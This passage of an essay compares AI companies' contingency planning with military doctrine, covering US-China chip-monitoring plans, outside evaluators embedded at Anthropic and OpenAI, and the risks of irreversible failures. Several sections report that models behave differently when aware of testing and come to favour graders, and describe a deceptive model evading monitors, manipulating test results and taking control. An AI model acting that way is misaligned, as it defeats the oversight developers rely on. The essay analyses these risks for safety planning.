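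The AI Futures Project's main scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), is also called Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains how the two countries would track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centers that both could inspect. The technology for checking what the chips were doing would take one to two years to prepare, so if a crisis left governments only six months to reach an agreement, they would need to have started that work beforehand.

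Plan A also covers what happens if the agreement collapses. The two countries would build new data centers with kill switches or in third countries, so that either side could disable the other's, according to a summary of an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Neither country could then keep the additional computing power and use it to race ahead. The group also sketched other plans, including Plan S, which aims for a much longer halt.

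Plan A is of limited use to a company because most of the decisions in it belong to governments. Alexander also admits that the scenario has the United States make only good decisions. A company could still prepare its part, for example by designing data centers that foreign inspectors could check without learning its trade secrets. The 2025 proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also need companies to prepare. It includes draft treaty text, its key assumptions and a series of stages leading up to the full agreement.

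The reaction to Plan A supports Bensinger's claim that written plans expose assumptions. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that chip controls would fail if researchers discovered and published a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The group replied that the plan already included measures to slow algorithmic progress, and Kokotajlo was open to stricter limits if there was enough political support. The reader could make this objection because the group had written down how its plan was supposed to work.

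*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) makes a more general case for alternatives. It describes most safety plans as "depth-first", meaning that each step can work only if the one before it does. It calls Google DeepMind's 2025 plan the best from any leading company, but counts eight conditions that must all hold for it to succeed. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, the plan would have only a 43 percent chance of success (0.9⁸). If there were instead three independent approaches, each with a 50 percent chance of working, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one worked.

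Having several approaches helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. A model that was very good at deceiving people might defeat its training, its monitors and its outside auditors, so the three could offer little more protection than one. The Manhattan Project's five routes were valuable partly because they could fail for different reasons. An AI company choosing alternatives should therefore ask what single discovery would defeat all of them, and prepare an option that would still work, such as stopping.

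### Staff time, guesses and false comfort

Detailed plans take a lot of time. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on Plan A, and a company's best safety researchers could do a great deal of research in that time. But planning for one company is a much smaller job than planning the world's next 14 years. A company can sketch most contingencies in a page and save the detailed work for those that would take longer to prepare for than the warning would allow. The AI Futures Project also gave its alternative plans much less detail than its main one.

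The probabilities in these plans are also guesses. The 75 percent chance of takeover under Plan E, for example, is not based on observed frequencies. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely governments were to adopt Plan A by the time he discussed it on a Lawfare podcast. Guesses are still useful when a decision does not depend on their exact values. Greenblatt could be wrong by a factor of two about both Plan A and Plan E, and more political will would still look well worth having. Guesses become dangerous when a company uses one to justify going ahead, such as by approving a model because someone estimated its risk at 4 percent and the limit was 5 percent.

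The most serious objection is that a plan can make people feel safer than they are. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, an essay by an alignment optimist, warns that good plans might give people an excuse to call for developing AI at full speed, which would be disastrous if the plans failed. The writer still decided it was better to be honest about promising ideas.

Other industries have had this problem. The sociologist Lee Clarke called some disaster plans "fantasy documents" because they reassure the public about events that the organization cannot really handle. Before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the pipeline company Alyeska had promised in its plan to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. The barge it needed was out of service that night, and the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive. Officials had approved the plan,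 and it probably made them less worried about a spill.

An AI company could make the same mistake with a well-written branch for shutting down a dangerous model. Outside assessors could check by asking the company without notice to shut down a harmless model and timing the shutdown.

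## Where the comparison with war breaks down

Armed forces plan under conditions that AI developers only partly share. Militaries have past wars to study, an enemy they can usually identify, a single chain of command, and civilian superiors who read their plans. Some of these differences count against the permissive reading of doctrine, others against the demanding one, and a few against both.

### Experience, and the evidence for doctrine

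Officers can write realistic branches because they know from past operations and exercises roughly how far trucks get on a muddy road and how often radios fail. AI companies have similar knowledge of data centers and ordinary software faults, and since the summer of 2026 they have had a little about rogue agents. A detailed branch for controlling a superintelligence might be mostly invention, so the demanding reading is weakest for that case.

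But the permissive reading also depends on experience. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders usually took the first workable option that came to mind without comparing it with others. They could do this because they had seen so many fires. A safety team facing its first superintelligence, however talented, would lack comparable experience and so have less reason to trust its instincts.

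Planning for nuclear war is the closest military parallel, since no two nuclear powers have ever fought one. Alain Enthoven, a young civilian analyst at the Pentagon, reportedly told an Air Force general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. The first unified US plan for such a war, which took effect in 1961, was enormously detailed but so rigid that the president had little way to spare China even if only the Soviet Union was fighting. Civilian officials pushed for a revision, and the 1962 version gave him several options, including holding back the attack on China. The revision supports the demanding reading's preference for alternatives, but the original plan is also a warning that planners without experience can produce a great deal of detail and still get the main choices wrong.

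Doctrine's record is hard to judge, because nobody can fight the same war twice with different doctrines. Writers remember the plans that worked, as they do with Patton's turn north. The German army practiced mission command better than most and lost both world wars, though mainly for other reasons. Between the wars, French officers used their experience from 1914–18 to build a doctrine of slow, tightly controlled attacks behind heavy artillery, and in 1940 the Germans moved too fast for it. Armies also ignore their own manuals, so an army's victory may not be evidence for the method it professes.

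Exercises and studies such as Shattuck and Woods's are better evidence, but they are small and mostly test single parts of the system. Both readings rely on doctrine's authority, so both deserve somewhat less confidence. The military ideas that deserve the most trust are those that make sense without any appeal to military experience. For example, whatever happened in the Ardennes, it makes sense to start early on a response that takes longer to prepare than the warning allows.

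### Losses that nobody can undo

Armies can often recover from a lost battle. In February 1943, German forces badly beat inexperienced American troops at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia. The Americans replaced the corps commander, retrained and returned to combat, and the last Axis forces in North Africa surrendered in May.

Some AI failures might be irreversible. A company cannot get back a model's weights once thieves have copied them, and people might never regain control from a superintelligence that had taken it. This is a serious problem for the permissive reading, because Eisenhower's advice to throw out the plans and start again depends on having time to do so.

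A general can reasonably risk an attack that he could repeat next month, but the same risk would be reckless for an AI developer that could lose everything at once. This difference also limits which branches, or contingency plans, are worth writing. A plan for the day after a superintelligence takes control would probably be useless, so the developer has to set the decision point earlier, when the evidence is still doubtful, and accept some false alarms.

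Commanders have sometimes faced that kind of risk. Winston Churchill wrote that Admiral John Jellicoe, who led Britain's main fleet in the First World War, was the only man on either side who could lose the war in an afternoon. In October 1914 Jellicoe wrote to the Admiralty that if a German fleet turned away from him he would not follow, because it might be leading him over mines or submarines. At Jutland in 1916 he turned away from a torpedo attack and the German fleet escaped, and many people criticized him for it. He may have been too cautious, but he had settled the general question in writing, and his superiors had approved his answer, before the battle.

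Supporters of the permissive reading can reply that developers encounter weaker systems before stronger ones. Shah makes this part of his case for iteration, and events in the summer of 2026 give it some support. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage, but people stopped them, and the companies had a chance to improve their security before building anything stronger.

Developers can learn from weak models about faults that strong models share. They learn much less from a model that behaves well only while it is too weak to succeed at misbehaving, because more good behavior at that stage would not show how it would behave once it was stronger. People can also learn the wrong lesson from a smaller case. European officers who watched the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 saw Japanese infantry take entrenched positions with terrible losses. Many concluded that determined men could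 still overcome machine guns, and they spent part of the decade before the First World War preparing on that assumption.

### Who plays the enemy

Moltke planned in detail only up to the first big battle because an enemy would then be working to upset his plans. Much of what can go wrong at an AI company involves no such enemy. A training run may produce a model with unexpected abilities, or a monitoring system may fail on a holiday weekend. A detailed plan for these problems should last longer than a battle plan would, which removes one of the best reasons for the permissive reading.

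Human attackers do act like a military enemy. Spies trying to steal a model and people looking for jailbreaks change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Military habits such as using red teams and distrusting defenses that have not yet faced an attacker fit this problem well. Rival companies are more like difficult allies. They respond to one another's releases and may push each other to move faster, but they generally want to win customers and have no interest in making a competitor's safeguards fail.

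Misaligned models are the hardest to fit into the comparison with war. A model that gives wrong answers because of a training error is only faulty. A model becomes something like an opponent if it has an aim that its developers would block, understands that they are watching, and acts to avoid detection. There is early evidence for some of these conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the group's earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that models behave differently when they are aware of testing or oversight. That work also found that, as one kind of training continues, models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over requests from users or OpenAI's leaders. Neither result shows a model with a long-term plan of its own.

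A capable opponent of this kind would weaken the demanding reading, because a test result usually triggers a branch, and the model could manipulate the result. Unlike an enemy army, the model would also be working inside the organization it opposed, since AI models already write much of their developers' code and help to monitor one another. This is closer to counterintelligence, where officers have to assume that a colleague may be working for the other side. They rely less on questioning suspects than on limiting what any one person can access. A company can limit a model's access in the same way before it has any evidence of bad intentions.

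### Nobody commands the rivals

No AI company can give its competitors orders the way Eisenhower could order an American army to stop attacking in one place and attack in another, so several developers have made their safety commitments depend on what competitors do.

Some branches therefore need more than one company to carry them out, and a single developer cannot gain the authority it lacks by planning more. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But each wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first. The proposals also did not specify what would start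 a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

Coalition commanders often lack full authority too, so the comparison with war is closer than it looks. In January 1945 Eisenhower wanted to pull back from Strasbourg to shorten his line, but he changed his plan after Charles de Gaulle refused to abandon the city and ordered French troops to hold it. Even enemies can prepare a shared response. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after discovering during the Cuban missile crisis how slowly their messages traveled.

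Emergency management is a better model than war for coordinating separate organizations. After disastrous fires in 1970, fire agencies in California developed what became the Incident Command System, which lets a city, a county and a federal agency work on one fire without any of them taking over the others. The agencies agree in advance on common terms, who does which job, and how their leaders will set objectives together. AI companies could make similar arrangements for a stolen model or an escaped agent, where they have a common interest. A long pause would be much harder to agree on, because the companies would be giving up something they are competing for.

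However, a developer can plan most of the missing branches without anyone else's consent. It can decide alone who may stop a training run or where it would store a model that it could not release. Because there is no common commander, a developer need not promise what its rivals will do, but it is still responsible for its own plans. The lack of a common commander is also a problem for the permissive reading. Mission command lets subordinates improvise because they serve the same purpose, and competing companies have no shared commander to state one. Each company could respond sensibly to the others' progress and still end up in a race that none of them wanted.

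### Who gains from going ahead

A company earns money and attracts investors by building stronger models, and the people who decide whether its safeguards are good enough usually own some of its shares. Officers have ambitions too, and armed services have exaggerated threats to win bigger budgets, but an officer planning an evacuation does not normally make money by going ahead instead of waiting for a safer day.

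Military planners also answer to civilians. By law, the Pentagon's top civilian policy official helps the defense secretary review contingency plans, and commanders brief the secretary on the important ones while they are still writing them. The reviewers can send a plan back, but review does little to improve a plan when the reviewers want the same answer as the planners. Before the Iraq war, for example, civilian leaders pressed for a smaller force and shared the planners' hopeful assumptions about what would happen afterward.

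AI companies mostly review themselves. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. This reliance on self-review weakens the permissive reading more than any argument about forecasting does. Armies give discretion to officers whose superiors can check how they use it, and a company that asks for the same discretion should expect similar checks. The problem for the demanding reading is that a company might write itself very lenient branches, such as ones with triggers so extreme that nobody will ever have to act on them.

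Nuclear power fits better here. The owners of a plant make money by running it, and an accident could harm people far from the site. In the United States, the regulator keeps its own inspectors at each plant, and operators must practice their emergency plans in graded exercises every two years. A missing contingency plan can also stop a project. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost billions of dollars and never entered commercial service, largely because local and state officials would not take part in evacuation planning. The comparison is limited because engineers understand a reactor far better than anyone understands a frontier model.

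### Secret plans and the people who may read them

The Pentagon keeps war plans secret, so the lack of a published plan for a war in Korea doesn't show that it has none. Critics may likewise be wrong to infer from published frameworks that an AI company has no branch for, say, a year-long pause. Secrecy therefore weakens the factual half of the demanding reading, the claim that companies lack such plans.

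Military secrecy gives very little support to the view that AI developers may keep their safety plans secret. Even a secret military plan is seen by the civilians who review it and the allies who must carry out parts of it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it would let outside evaluators see that information and report their conclusions. These are fair reasons for hiding how a safeguard works or how much computing power a model used, but poor reasons for hiding who has the authority to stop a training run.

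Outside access grew quickly during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Other reviews were much narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also done for METR, was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing.

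Anthropic announced better terms on October 15. It gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and kept the right to require some redactions. It gave up its veto over their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR can also disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so an outsider who reads a heavily redacted report can at least tell how much is missing.

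OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but pointed out that they had not been given the employee-level access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce, one of the four, also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

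| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, and whether it keeps its safety commitments | Employee-like, for a team of six |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with limits on which employees they may talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by scored trial and error), with a test of its monitors planned | Versions of the model and records from that run |
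| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Selected models, tests and transcripts for six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What a model's internal workings reveal during training | Analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators' remit determines whether any of this covers contingency plans. In September, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators verify that a company follows its "safety practices and commitments" and report incidents (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). That is broad enough to include a branch that Anthropic has promised to prepare, but less clearly includes one that nobody has promised. The remit in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) comes closer to including unpromised branches, because Anthropic expects evaluators to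 follow its decisions and "identify blind spots", and a missing plan is a blind spot. METR's published reviews in November mostly examined whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold that would trigger a response, and less whether the response was ready.

The stated remits at OpenAI are narrower. All four assessors study models, or the tests and monitors used on them. Of the five parts of a usable branch, they check the indicators. None has the stated job of finding out who would act on a bad result, what that person would do, or whether the resources would be ready. Transluce will see some of the company's safety cases and might come across such plans there. The omission is a little surprising because Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as how it responds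 to worrying behavior, as on its models.

The assessors also have trouble learning what people inside the company think. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation. These limits matter for contingency plans because documents may name a person who can stop a run, but only conversations are likely to reveal that nobody believes she would. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

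The independence of outside evaluators is another difficulty. Gyges, writing a month before Anthropic announced its terms, argued that METR could not be a real check on the company because it had too few staff, its staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR had disclosed the social ties itself. The new terms answer part of this complaint, but while a defense secretary can make a general rewrite a plan, METR still cannot make Anthropic do so. Anthropic is also paying Accenture to evaluate it, though it admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs and equipment.

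Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models for which a plan to store, retrain or delete would matter most. But its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the company's closest equivalent to a civilian superior who reads a war plan. The committee could ask to see the plan for a model that OpenAI can neither release nor safely keep, and ask the assessors whether the plan would work.
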